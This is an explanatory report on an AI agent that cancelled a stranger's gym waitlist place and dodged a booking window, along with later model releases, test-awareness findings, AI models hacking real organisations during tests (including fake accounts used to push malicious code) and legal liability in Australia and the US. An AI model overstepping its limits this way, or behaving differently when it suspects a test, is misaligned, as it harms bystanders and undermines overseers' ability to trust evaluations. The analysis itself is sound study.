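However, a completion is a single output from the model, and an agent may need many to finish one task. If each carried an independent 0.01 percent risk, a task with 100 completions would go wrong about 1 percent of the time. Most completions also involve no restriction that the model could work around, so the rate among those that do involve one must be higher than the average.

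Opus 5.5 followed on 22 September. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), it is much less likely than other recent models to take actions that are hard to reverse or to act outside the boundaries it has been given. Cancelling a stranger's waitlist place was hard to reverse, so this kind of improvement might have prevented it. The model also had the best scores so far in Anthropic's automated audit. The audit used roughly 2,000 scenarios, compared with about 750 for Opus 4.6, according to Franzen's *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks* (2026). Anthropic had broadened its testing to include longer tasks, impossible tasks and scenarios based on real incidents.

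A model that oversteps its instructions less often can still obey a harmful one. When Anthropic tested Opus 5.5 as an agent without the extra safeguards in the public product, it refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of all the models compared. In the gym case, Bird's question was ambiguous. Better restraint would help if he was only asking what was possible, but it might not protect the people ahead on the waitlist if a member told the agent outright to remove them.

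Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 came out on 9 November. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a review of their system card, lists tests on impossible tasks, escapes from isolated environments and the publication of harmful code. Mowshowitz tentatively agreed with Anthropic that the risk from misaligned behaviour remained "low". Anthropic had called it "very low" until that summer, and changed the rating with the 5.1 models because recent incidents in hacking tests had made the company less certain. The rating concerns catastrophic harm, so it could stay the same even if a model often did lesser harm, such as cancelling gym bookings.

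### Models that recognise a test

Good results mean less if a model behaves well because it suspects it is being tested. In OpenAI's replayed programming tasks, the share of cases where a model's written reasoning showed awareness of a test rose from 2.8 percent for Sol to 9.6 percent for Astra. OpenAI therefore repeated the comparison using only tasks where neither model had shown this awareness, and Astra still received about 57 percent fewer serious flags than Sol. So stated suspicion doesn't explain that improvement, though a model may recognise a test without writing it down.

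Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, was more doubtful. It found that Astra, at its highest reasoning setting, showed awareness of being tested in about half of the samples. Because of this and the short testing period, Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence about the model either way.

Anthropic looks for signs that a model is aware of being tested, both inside the model and in its text. One score it uses for this was high in 43 percent of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2 and 36 percent for Opus 5.5, according to cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. The post argues that Anthropic has given little indication of how much this awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Without that information, a reader can't tell how far to discount a good audit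 score.

A request to book a gym class offers few signs of a test, so an agent handling the request may behave more like the models in OpenAI's replayed programming tasks than like those in Apollo's tests. The opposite danger, which several incidents illustrate, is that an agent may mistake a real system for a simulation and treat real people as part of the exercise.

### Break-ins during testing

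In July, several OpenAI models, including Sol and an unreleased prototype, broke into Hugging Face, a platform for AI researchers, during a test of their hacking ability. RMIT University's *Anthropic’s Claude hacks outside companies* (2026) reports that they reached four organisations. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) stressed that OpenAI had deliberately left off the safeguards that usually restrict such activity, so the event did not reflect normal use.

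OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. *Anthropic says its Claude models hacked three real companies during internal testing* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents, which it announced on 30 July. Six weeks later, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) added a fourth, from January, which the first search had missed and which involved an early version of Opus 4.6. So an early version of the model Bird used had already gained unauthorised access to an outsider's system before the gym incident, but Anthropic did not know this until August.

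In all four cases, the testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected. In AISI's own incident, which it reported on 4 August, the testers had deliberately switched internet access on. They had asked Mythos 5 to retrieve a piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. In one case, it used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

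Meta followed in August. Information Age reports that one of Meta's models had hacked another company during a test, after a configuration error gave the model internet access.

| Case | Who ran the agent | Was hacking part of the task? | Who suffered | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gym | A private user | No | One person on a waitlist | The agent told Bird, who later told the ABC |
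| OpenAI | The developer | Yes, within the test | Hugging Face and others | OpenAI announced it |
| Anthropic | The developer and a testing partner | Yes, within the test | Outside organisations | Anthropic searched old test records |
| AISI | Government testers | Yes, within the test | Outside people and organisations, including a developer | AISI published a report |
| Meta | The developer | Not stated | Another company | Meta announced it |

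The gym case did by far the least damage, but in one respect it is more troubling than the laboratory cases. The laboratories had told their models to hack something, and the models attacked the wrong target, often on the assumption that nothing around them was real. Bird's agent was doing a chore, so neither explanation applies to it. It also ran on a publicly available model, so the point about missing safeguards, though fair for the laboratory tests, offers little reassurance here.

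Anthropic at first described its incidents as more of an operational failure than an alignment failure. By the end of August, its *Improving our alignment and security practices* (2026) also named two alignment problems besides the security failure: motivated reasoning, and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. The second describes the gym agent's conduct well, even though the tasks have almost nothing else in common.

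The incidents give Steinberger's view mixed support. Nolan reports that Opus 4.7 continued its attack after apparent evidence that the system was real, while an internal research model, the newest of the three that Anthropic disclosed in July, stopped once it concluded that its target was not part of the exercise. But XenoSpectrum reports that AISI and Anthropic both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested, although it is newer than Opus 4.6 and ranked above it for general behaviour. Models released after Mythos 5 behaved better, but AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether this was because of improved training or because the models were aware of the test.

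The cases also differ in how they were discovered. Bird learned of the cancellation within the same conversation. According to Chan (2026), in *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage*, Anthropic found its incidents by searching stored records, in one case about seven months afterwards, and two of the affected organisations said they had not noticed the activity. If companies can miss an intrusion into their own computer systems, a gym member who drops one place on a waitlist, or is removed from it, will rarely suspect an AI agent.

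### Disclosure as marketing

Kay, of Illumio, told Information Age it was "convenient and concerning" that the biggest AI companies had found the same problem at about the same time. He considered their disclosures necessary and responsible, but also "highly effective hype marketing", because they advertised what the models can do and suggested that only those models would be fast enough to defend against attacks by similar models.

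Anthropic began its search because of OpenAI's disclosure, which is a simpler explanation for the timing. AISI, which has no model to sell, also reported its incident that summer. Alarm about AI agents is also good for Illumio's own business.

The commercial effect could be good or bad. Nolan notes that OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing stock market listings expected to value them at more than $1 trillion each, and that fears about autonomous agents could put those listings at risk. Matt Warren, a cyber security professor at RMIT, found it interesting that the companies had disclosed the incidents publicly instead of only contacting the victims privately. He warned that criminals would also learn from the publicity what the models can do.

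Kay's charge is a good reason to be wary of the tone and omissions of such announcements. It is a weaker reason to doubt that the events happened, because Anthropic says it notified the affected organisations, and any of them could contradict a false account.

### Why a count of incidents is not a rate

The disclosures in mid-2026 can't show that newer models misbehave more often, though they could give that impression. Calculating a rate would require knowing how many times agents could have overstepped, including the times they didn't. Nobody knows, for example, how many agents came across a flaw in a booking system that spring and left it alone.

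A newer model can cause more incidents than an older one even if it exploits a smaller share of the flaws it finds. Suppose the older model exploits one in every 1,000 flaws and the newer one exploits one in 10,000. If the older model finds a million flaws in a year, it causes 1,000 incidents. If the newer model is more popular and better at finding flaws, it might find 50 million and cause 5,000 incidents.

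The incident rate in Anthropic's two searches depends heavily on which runs are counted. The first search found three incidents in 141,006 runs, or about one in 47,000. After finding the fourth, the company searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious, which puts the rate at about one in 120 million. This doesn't mean Claude became 2,500 times safer, because the wider search included many transcripts in which the model had no way of reaching the internet. Only 9.2 million showed enough sign of access to need a closer look.

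The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that Opus 4.7 attacked the same company's website in four runs, which Anthropic treats as one incident. Counting each run separately would raise the total number of incidents from four to at least seven.

Controlled tests do produce rates, but each rate applies only to the conditions of its test. AISI's 9 in 43 comes from Mythos 5 attempting a hacking challenge with its safeguards off. Its similarity to Aikido's 2 in 10 for Opus 4.6 doesn't show that the models are equally reckless. Anthropic gives a similar warning on its alignment research blog about rates from its own deliberate searches for failures. The researchers often adapt a scenario to the model they are studying, so a lower rate for another model may only mean that they haven't found the scenario that would make that model fail.

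The most direct test of Steinberger's claim would be to run newer models through Aikido's imitation gym with the same messages and the same missing check. Ten runs per model would again be too few. In a hundred runs, a model that cancels a stranger's booking 2 percent of the time would do so about twice, and Opus 4.6 would do so about twenty times if Aikido's result is close to its true rate.

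## Who could be liable under Australian law

Nobody can sue or prosecute an AI model. "Software is not a legal person," the technology lawyer Hayden Delaney told the ABC, as quoted by The Next Web, and "only a legal person can be liable at law". A legal person is a human or an organisation, such as a company, that can hold rights and owe duties. Liability for the cancelled waitlist place must therefore fall on Bird, OpenClaw's developers, Anthropic, the booking software provider or the gym, or on nobody.

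Calling the software an "agent" doesn't change this. In law, an agent is a person authorised to act for someone else, the principal. Adrian McCullagh of the University of Queensland argues that "AI agent" is a technological label and not an accurate legal description, because software cannot give legal assent or bear responsibility. The abstract of his article appears in Legal Theory Blog's *McCullagh on Silicon Agents* (2026).

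No police investigation, charge or lawsuit over the gym incident has become public. Any view of how the law would apply therefore relies on reading the statutes and assuming that Bird's account is accurate.

### Changing data without authority

Part 10.7 of the Commonwealth Criminal Code, Australia's main federal criminal statute, contains the computer offences. Two of them could cover the cancellation. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Criminal Code Act 1995* (2026) gives the text in force on 18 February, a month or two before the incident:

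| | Section 477.2 | Section 478.1 |
|---|---|---|
| What the person must do | Cause an unauthorised modification of data held in a computer | Cause unauthorised access to, or modification of, restricted data |
| What the person must know | That the modification is unauthorised | That the access or modification is unauthorised |
| Further state of mind | Recklessness about whether the change impairs access to data, or the data's reliability, security or operation | Intention to cause the access or modification |
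| Maximum penalty | 10 years in prison | 2 years in prison |

The cancellation was clearly a modification, because the Code defines the term to include altering, removing or adding data. This applies whether the booking software erased the stranger's entry or only marked it as cancelled. Any early bookings would also be modifications, because they added data.

Under section 476.2, a modification is unauthorised if the person "is not entitled to cause" it. A gym member is entitled to cancel their own reservation, but nothing suggests that this gym allowed members to cancel each other's. The server accepted the request because an authorisation check was missing, but that did not give Bird any right to remove somebody else.

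The early bookings are a harder case. Bird was entitled to book classes for himself, and the gym's rule restricted only how far ahead he could book. A prosecutor could argue that he had no right to book earlier than that. The defence could reply that breaking a booking rule is a matter between a member and the gym, not a crime.

Section 476.2 also defines "causes" to include conduct that "substantially contributes to" a modification. Bird gave the agent access to his gym account and asked it about the waitlist, and the cancellation would not have happened otherwise. The Code covers changes that a computer's operation brings about "directly or indirectly", so the agent's involvement would probably not break the chain of causation. The same wording might cover Anthropic and OpenClaw's developers, since the agent could not have worked without the model or the software. But they contributed no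 more to this cancellation than to any other task their products carried out that day, and a court might not consider that substantial.

The location of the servers would probably not matter, because the Code gives these offences an extended geographical reach.

### A waitlist behind a login

Section 478.1 applies only to restricted data, meaning computer data to which "access is restricted by an access control system". It is debatable whether the gym's waitlist qualifies, because the server checked who Bird was but not whether the reservation was his.

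The argument that it does qualify is that members needed a login to use the system, so the public could not reach the waitlist. The Parliament of Australia's *Hackers, Fraudsters and Botnets*, a committee report on cyber crime, summarises the offence as "Hacking password protected data", and AustLII's *Computer-Based Crime*, a guide to the law, also gives a password as an example of an access control system. The definition doesn't require the restriction to be a good one or to have kept out the accused.

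The defence would answer that Bird's login was genuine and that, once he was logged in, nothing restricted cancellations. The app's lack of a cancel button would not help the prosecution much, since a missing button is hardly an access control system. Courts also tend to resolve real doubt about what a criminal offence covers in favour of the accused. Still, the wording seems to favour the prosecution slightly, because the test is whether access to the data is restricted, and it was restricted for most people.

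Section 477.2, which carries the heavier penalty, doesn't mention restricted data, so the dispute matters less than it seems. A Slashdot reader made this point to someone who thought no crime could be committed against an unprotected system. The reader was right that the Code has two separate offences, but he didn't mention the state of mind that each requires.

Section 477.2 instead requires a risk of impairment. Deleting a genuine entry arguably makes a waitlist less reliable, since it no longer shows who joined and in what order. The prosecution wouldn't have to prove that any impairment occurred, only that the person was reckless about it.

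### What Bird knew when he asked

Both offences require the person to know that the modification is unauthorised, and on Bird's account he did not know there would be a modification. The law firm Sydney Criminal Lawyers says the Code defines knowledge as awareness that something exists or "will exist in the ordinary course of events". When Bird asked his question, he could not expect that a stranger's booking would be cancelled in the ordinary course of events.

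The prosecution could point out that he already knew the agent had found a way around the booking window, which might show he was aware of some risk. *5.4 Recklessness*, part of the Attorney-General's Department's guide to the Code, defines recklessness as being aware of a substantial risk and unjustifiably taking it. But the Code only allows proof of knowledge to satisfy a requirement of recklessness, not the reverse.

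Section 478.1 also requires intention, which would be equally difficult to prove. Under the Code, a person intends a result if they mean to bring it about or are aware that it will happen in the ordinary course of events. Bird wanted a better place on the list, but that doesn't prove he meant the agent to delete somebody's entry, because the gym's staff could have moved him up legitimately. If he was only asking whether a move was possible, the case for intention is even weaker.

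A prosecutor would also struggle to rely on what the agent "knew", because the offences concern the state of mind of the person who causes the modification, and the agent isn't a person. Its message mentioned "other people's reservations", which would have been strong evidence against a person who had written it before sending the request. No Australian court is known to have treated a model's output as its user's knowledge.

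Bird plainly told the agent to change another member's entry only once, when he asked it to restore the place. Adding data is also a modification, and he may have had no right to make that change either. The attempt failed, and it would be hard to justify spending public money to prosecute him for trying to repair the damage.

Nobody else appears to have met the test for knowledge. Anthropic and OpenClaw's developers knew nothing of this gym. The provider left data exposed and the gym used its software, but neither caused anyone to modify the data in the sense these offences require. A person who knowingly did what the agent did would probably have committed a crime, but on the known facts, probably nobody could be convicted.

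### If he asked again

A second run would be different because Bird now knows what the agent can do. How different depends on what he asked for:

| What must be proved | The question he asked | The same question again, with the same settings | An instruction to repeat what it did last time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge that the modification is unauthorised | Apparently missing | Disputable | Present |
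| Recklessness about impairment (section 477.2) | Doubtful | Probably present | Present |
| Intention to modify the data (section 478.1) | Apparently missing | Doubtful | Present |

The case would be simplest if the user told the agent to repeat the cancellation. The agent would then be a tool, and the user would be in much the same position as someone who sent the request by hand.

The middle case is harder. Going by Aikido's runs, a user who repeats the question might expect a cancellation perhaps one time in five. That could easily be a substantial risk, and a better waitlist place would hardly justify taking it. But a cancellation that usually doesn't happen is not a result that "will exist in the ordinary course of events".

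The prosecution could reply by relying on section 477.2, which does not specify a state of mind for causing the modification. The Attorney-General's Department's *5.6 Offences that do not specify fault elements* explains that the prosecution must then prove intention for the person's conduct and recklessness for its circumstances or results. If the cancellation counts as a result of the user's message, recklessness about whether it happens would be enough. The user would also know that members have no right to remove each other, and therefore that any such cancellation was unauthorised.

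The defence would argue that a person can't know a modification is unauthorised without knowing that it will happen. A court could adopt either reading. Section 478.1 is safer for the user because it expressly requires intention. Even under that section, a user who kept asking the same question until a rival disappeared from the list would have trouble persuading a jury that he was only curious.

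If the user repeated the question but set the agent to get his approval before each change, he would have taken a reasonable precaution and would be responsible mainly for what he approved.

### The Victorian offences

State law still applies alongside the Commonwealth offences, and the Crimes Act in Victoria, Bird's home state, has close equivalents. Under section 247C, quoted in Criminal Solicitors Melbourne's *Have you been charged with Unauthorised Modification of Data to Cause Impairment?*, a person must modify data without authorisation, know that the modification is unauthorised, and either intend to cause impairment or be reckless about it. The maximum penalty is 10 years in prison. Section 247G covers restricted data and carries up to two years. Criminal Solicitors Melbourne's *Have you been charged with Unauthorised Access* explains that this is a summary offence, which a magistrate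 decides without a jury.

Both Victorian offences require the knowledge that Bird apparently lacked, so they would probably fail for the same reason as the Commonwealth ones.

Victorian law might also be more lenient about a second run. The Victorian Law Reform Commission's *5. Other recklessness offences in Victoria* finds that recklessness has a fairly consistent meaning across the Crimes Act, based on the case of *Campbell*. Under that test, the person must foresee that the result is probable. The Commonwealth Code refers instead to a substantial risk, and a one in five chance could be substantial without being probable.

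### What the displaced member could claim

Civil law does not generally require a guilty mind. A person suing for negligence must show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and caused them damage. The displaced member could plausibly argue that several of the possible defendants were careless, but would have very little damage to show.

If Bird was careless, it was in how he supervised the agent. Delaney writes in *Agency reimagined* (2026), an article for his law firm, Thomson Geer, that organisations may face liability if they owed a duty and the harm was foreseeable and avoidable through better design, testing, supervision or safeguards. Bird was a private individual, so this advice doesn't fit him exactly. But after the early booking, he had some reason to expect another workaround, and he could have required the agent to ask first. Delaney also notes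 that agents may respond differently to similar inputs, which makes it harder to decide what was foreseeable.

The same reasoning could apply to OpenClaw's developers, whose default settings let an agent run commands without approval. They could reply that they documented stricter settings and left the choice to the user. They would also say they had no connection with the gym or its members, and a court might hesitate to find that developers of free software owe a duty to everyone affected by their users' agents.

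Anthropic had described over-eager behaviour in its February system card, so it could hardly call it unforeseeable, but it could cite its testing and disclosure as evidence of reasonable care. Slashdot readers argued over a similar division of responsibility. One compared Bird to a driver, who is responsible for reckless driving when the carmaker is not. Another replied that the manufacturer is liable if the driver steps on the brake and the car accelerates. The brake comparison fits if Bird was only asking the model a question, but not if he was giving it an order.

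The provider was probably the most careless of the five, because omitting the check was a well-known mistake that it had avoided elsewhere in the same system. However, its main contract was presumably with the gym. The displaced member might have accepted some terms when creating an account, but these are not public.

The member had a contract with the gym, and if the gym broke a promise in it, the member could bring a claim without proving negligence. But a gym with a waitlist usually promises only to offer a place if one becomes free, and many gyms reserve the right to change bookings. The Australian Consumer Law also guarantees that a business will provide its services with due care and skill. The gym could argue that it bought its software from a major provider and could not inspect it. The member could reply that the gym chose the provider, and that keeping the list accurate was part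 of the service.

The small size of the loss is an obstacle to all these claims. Suppose the class was worth $30 and the person in first place had a 70 percent chance of getting in. If rejoining at the back of the waitlist cut that chance to 10 percent, they lost 60 percent of $30, or $18. Filing a claim would probably cost more than that. A member who pays a flat monthly fee might not have lost any money, and courts do not normally award damages in negligence for annoyance alone.

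The practical remedies are much simpler. The gym could apologise to the member, offer them a free class and, if its rules allowed, suspend Bird.

### Terms of use

AI suppliers usually try to pass the risk to their customers. Astris Law's *When Your AI Agent Gets It Wrong, Who Carries the Can?* (2026) describes standard terms that exclude any promise that the output is accurate, make the customer responsible for using it, cap the supplier's liability and often require the customer to cover the supplier's losses. Large businesses can sometimes negotiate these terms, but customers who accept them by clicking a button cannot. Open-source licences usually disclaim warranties too.

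Such terms would matter if Bird had to pay the displaced member and wanted to recover the money from Anthropic. They would not prevent the member from suing Anthropic directly, because, as Astris Law points out, a contract binds only those who agreed to it, and the member had no agreement with Anthropic. The member would still need to establish that Anthropic owed them a duty of care, a question no Australian court has decided for an AI agent.

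### A lost flight or medical appointment

The stranger would have a stronger legal position if the loss were larger. Suppose an agent cancels a stranger's confirmed seat on a full flight, and the stranger pays $900 for another ticket and $200 for a hotel. The stranger now has receipts for a $1,100 loss. They would probably claim against the airline first, because it had agreed to carry them. The airline might then try to recover the money from the agent's user, and its records would show which account sent the cancellation.

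Cancelling a medical appointment could cause physical harm, which negligence law is much readier to compensate than the loss of a gym waitlist place. *Agentic AI*, a guide by the law firm Mallesons, discusses negligence mainly for agents that could cause property damage, injury or death. If an agent cancelled a patient's specialist appointment and the patient's illness worsened over the next three months, the clinic would have to explain why its system allowed the cancellation. The user would also find it hard to argue that the harm was unforeseeable.

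Proof would still be a problem. The patient would have to show that the delay probably made the illness worse, not just that it might have. A patient who lost a place on a waiting list rather than a confirmed appointment would also have to show that an appointment would have opened up in time. And the patient would have to discover that an agent was involved, since a clinic's cancellation notice might not identify who sent the request.

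The criminal offences would still require knowledge and intention if the agent had cancelled a flight instead of a gym place, so a user who honestly did not expect the cancellation could escape conviction despite doing far more damage. The greater harm might make police more willing to investigate, and it might affect the sentence.

### Whether there is a legal gap

The Next Web said the gym case was in "something of a legal vacuum", with little settled law on which of the possible defendants is responsible. Delaney's remark supports only part of this. It rules out the software, but no person or company. In his March article for Thomson Geer, he wrote that agentic AI "does not require Australian law to be reinvented", though he acknowledged that there were few cases.

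Other law firms go further and tell businesses to expect liability. Mallesons considers it safest to assume that a business will be liable for what its AI agent does, because the law treats the agent as an IT system. Mallesons explains that a principal generally isn't liable for a human agent who acts outside their actual and apparent authority, and that an employer generally isn't liable for an employee who goes off "on a frolic of their own". A business may not be able to rely on these rules when its AI agent goes rogue.

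A user could therefore be worse off with an AI agent than with a human assistant. If a human assistant had cancelled the stranger's place without permission, Bird could have said he never authorised it, and the stranger could have sued the assistant. With an AI agent, Bird may not be able to rely on that argument, and the stranger has no assistant to sue.

Astris Law supports the firms' view with three decisions:

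- In a case against the hotel comparison site Trivago, Australia's Federal Court held the company liable for misleading consumers, partly through an algorithm that favoured the booking site paying the highest fee. Trivago later had to pay $44.7 million in penalties.
- A Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was a separate entity, and held the airline responsible for wrong advice about bereavement fares.
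- In *Quoine*, a Singapore case about automated trades at 250 times the market price, the court looked to what the programmer knew when writing a deterministic algorithm, meaning one that always gives the same output for the same input.

These decisions make it hard for a business to blame its software for what the software tells or sells to customers. They are less helpful in the gym case. Trivago and Air Canada were dealing with their own customers, whereas Bird was a private person whose agent harmed someone he had no dealings with. *Quoine* concerned contracts, and its solution is hard to apply to a trained model, because no programmer at Anthropic wrote an instruction to cancel gym bookings. Astris Law notes that none of the systems was a fully autonomous agent. Newcomb and Webb, in *The Secret Agent*, agree that an agent's actions must ultimately be attributable to a person, but say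 it is unknown whether the existing principles apply to autonomous agents.

The firms are also paid to advise businesses, so they have reason to recommend caution. Their advice to "assume you are liable" is sensible for a company, but it is not a prediction of how a court would rule on a gym member.

Fintoni argues in *Am I Responsible For My Irresponsible Ai Agent?* that when an agent breaks the rules, the fine and the records are in the user's name. The provider's records probably do name Bird, since the agent used Bird's login. But there has been no fine, and an account name in a server log does not show what the account holder knew.

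The gap in criminal law is therefore real. A user can benefit from his agent's conduct without committing an offence if he did not know about it, even where knowing would have made him criminally liable. The gap in civil law is smaller than The Next Web suggests. Several of the candidates could be liable, but nobody has tested this, and a claim would achieve little when the loss is worth $18.

One reader on Slashdot wanted to close the gap in criminal law by punishing users regardless of intent, and warned that dishonest people would otherwise use their agents as an excuse. That danger is real, but such a rule would also punish someone whose agent did something no reasonable person could have predicted. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026), which mentions the gym case, describes a similar dispute over whether AI companies should be strictly liable for harm that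 their agents cause, or liable only when they failed to take reasonable precautions. Under strict liability, the displaced member would not have to prove that Anthropic was careless, but would still have to prove a loss.

### Proposals since August

In April, around the time of the incident, the Australian Government's *Senate Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence AI Government response* (2026) still described established laws as the foundation for dealing with AI risks. The gym case did not visibly change that position, but a more serious case did. In September, OpenAI told the government that one of its agents had breached a Medicare data portal in June. Later that month, the Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026) reported that new laws from 2027 might require AI companies to report such breaches, and that law enforcement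 action was possible.

On 10 November, the government released 18 recommendations from a review of the Medicare incident and accepted all of them. It also announced a dedicated AI safety regulator. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the regulator could impose significant penalties on AI companies that break mandatory safety rules, refuse independent checks of their models or fail to report cyber incidents quickly.

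News reports differed on how firm the reporting duty was. The Express Tribune's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* (2026), a Reuters story, presented it as a decision. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) quotes the recommendation itself, which is only that the government "consider" mandatory reporting of events such as misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents involving agents. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the published review created no new duty and set no starting date.

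The review also suggested a "failure to prevent" offence. According to Information Age, a company would commit the offence if it was responsible for developing a model that engaged in harmful conduct and had not taken reasonable steps to prevent the harm. Prosecutors would examine the company's precautions instead of whether anyone knew about a particular act. Tony Burke, the minister for home affairs and cybersecurity, said there should never be an "argument that someone didn't know the computer was loaded". Dynamic Business' *Australia could be first to criminalise AI companies that cause harm* reports that Australia would be the first country with such an offence.

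Some Australian AI specialists wanted OpenAI prosecuted over Medicare. Information Age reports that when a journalist asked Prime Minister Anthony Albanese whether the company had escaped charges because its conduct was technically legal, he gave no direct answer. As of 20 November, the AI safety regulator was still at the planning stage and changes to criminal law were only a possibility, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Advances Planned AI Safety Regulator After Medicare Access Incident* (2026).

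Of the five parties that might be liable in the gym case, the proposed offence would cover only Anthropic, because the others did not develop the model. It would probably not apply to events before it became law. In a similar future case, liability would depend largely on whether Parliament counted a lost waitlist place as harmful conduct, and on what it considered reasonable steps. A court could see Anthropic's published test results as a precaution or as proof that the company had released a model with a known fault.

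Even under a reporting duty, Anthropic could report only incidents it knew about, and there is no sign that Bird told the company about this one. The reports on the proposals also don't mention any new right to compensation for people harmed by an agent.

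## How the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom treat the same question

If the agent had removed the stranger from a waitlist in San Francisco, Paris or Manchester, prosecutors would face much the same difficulty as in Melbourne, because computer offences there also depend on what a person knew or intended, and Bird says he only asked a question. The laws differ more on what counts as unauthorised and what the displaced member could claim.

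### The American anti-hacking law

The main federal statute is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), which dates from 1986. It creates crimes and also lets victims sue. The official text on govinfo, the US government's document site, includes four offences that might cover the agent's conduct:

| Offence in section 1030 | Conduct | State of mind |
|---|---|---|
| (a)(2) | Accessing a computer without authorisation, or exceeding authorised access, and obtaining information | Intentional access |
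| (a)(5)(A) | Sending a program, code or command that causes unauthorised damage | Knowledge of the sending, and intention to cause the damage |
| (a)(5)(B) | Accessing a computer without authorisation and causing damage | Intentional access, and recklessness about the damage |
| (a)(5)(C) | Accessing a computer without authorisation and causing damage and loss | Intentional access |

The copy on CustomsMobile, last checked for updates on 11 November 2026, has the same wording for the three damage offences.

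Damage means any impairment to the integrity or availability of data, so removing a genuine waitlist entry probably qualifies. But (a)(5)(A) requires an intention to cause damage, which Bird apparently lacked. The other two damage offences probably don't apply to somebody with a valid login, because they don't cover people who exceed their authorised access. The offence of obtaining information does cover them, so a gym member could be in more legal danger for reading the queue than for deleting someone from it.

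It is also unclear whether the agent exceeded Bird's access. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a police sergeant who ran a licence plate search in exchange for a payment had not exceeded his authorised access, because he was entitled to search the database, though not for that purpose. The Court compared authorisation to a gate that is either up or down. *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization* (Wu, 2026) notes that the Court did not decide whether limits other than login credentials count as gates.

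At the gym, no technical barrier stopped a logged-in member from accessing another member's reservation. This helps the defence more than it would in Australia, where the test is whether the person was entitled to cause the cancellation.

A private claim under the CFAA would be harder still. A plaintiff relying on financial loss must show at least $5,000 of it within a year. The gym place falls far short, and so does the $1,100 flight in the earlier example, unless the company's costs of investigating and restoring its data make up the difference. No minimum applies if the violation affected, or could have affected, someone's medical care, so the cancelled specialist appointment could qualify. The Act also bars claims for negligent software design, so the displaced member couldn't use it to sue the provider, Anthropic or OpenClaw's developers for careless programming.

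### Amazon v. Perplexity

Six days before the ABC published Bird's story, the US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit ruled on who "accesses" a website when an AI agent uses it. WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) says it was the first federal appeals court to consider how the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) applies to agents.

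The AI company Perplexity makes a browser, Comet, with an optional agent that can shop for its user. Before the release, Amazon told Perplexity that it would not allow Perplexity's AI products in its store. Amazon could have blocked the agent if it had identified itself, but Perplexity declined to make it do so. Amazon sued in November 2025 and won a preliminary injunction in March 2026.

The appeals court vacated the injunction on 4 August. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder?* (2026), the judges reasoned that the CFAA punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer, which means a person, and that the agent was only a tool. They concluded that the user, not Perplexity, accessed Amazon's computers, because Comet sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers and receives navigation instructions, but only the user's browser communicates with Amazon. On 10 September, the court rejected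 another attempt by Amazon to block the agent, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

Bird's setup was similar, since OpenClaw presumably sent the requests to the gym from his computer. By the court's reasoning, Bird, not Anthropic or the developers of OpenClaw, accessed the gym's server.

That still wouldn't make him guilty, because the access has to be intentional. At the hearing, Judge John Hinderaker asked, "Does an AI agent ever have intent?", according to a report on Stockopedia. The judges didn't need to answer that question to reach their ruling. They worried that Amazon's theory could expose ordinary users to criminal liability, and they relied on the rule of lenity, under which courts resolve real ambiguity in a criminal statute against liability.

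The gym case also differs from Amazon's because the agent interfered with somebody else's booking, which Bird could not lawfully have done by hand either. In Amazon's case, the users were shopping through their own accounts, and Amazon objected only to the tool they used.

Wu thinks the location of the software is a poor test, because agents increasingly run on their providers' servers. He would ask whose task the agent was carrying out. If it was the user's, he would presume that the agent had the user's permissions, unless the provider had started using the access for its own ends. Nothing suggests that Anthropic gained anything from the waitlist, so by this test the agent was carrying out Bird's task. But Bird had no permission to cancel a stranger's reservation, and so could not pass that permission on to the agent.

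The judges said they were not deciding whether Perplexity could avoid other claims, "including tort claims" (McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*), so a negligence suit against a developer remains possible. In a comment below McCarthy's article, the law professor Eric Goldman asks where the decision leaves users if the company is not the one accessing the website. The judges noted that Amazon can still regulate its users through its terms of service, and a gym could do the same.

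### California's law on AI defences

In California, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI cannot argue in defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Assembly Bill 316, signed in October 2025, added this rule to the state's Civil Code as section 1714.46. It would cover Anthropic, OpenClaw's developers and Bird. Public.Law's *Civil Code section 1714.46* shows that defendants can still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others.

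Bird could not defend himself by saying that the agent had acted on its own, but he could use many of the same facts to argue that no reasonable person would have expected it to cancel a stranger's booking. The warning he had from the early booking would again count against him. All three defendants could also blame the provider for the missing ownership check.

The law doesn't create a new right to compensation. The displaced member would still need an ordinary claim, such as one based on the general duty to take care, which the California Legislature summarises in its analysis of the bill. California courts are usually reluctant to award negligence damages for purely financial losses. The member might therefore recover nothing, even if the defendant can't blame the AI.

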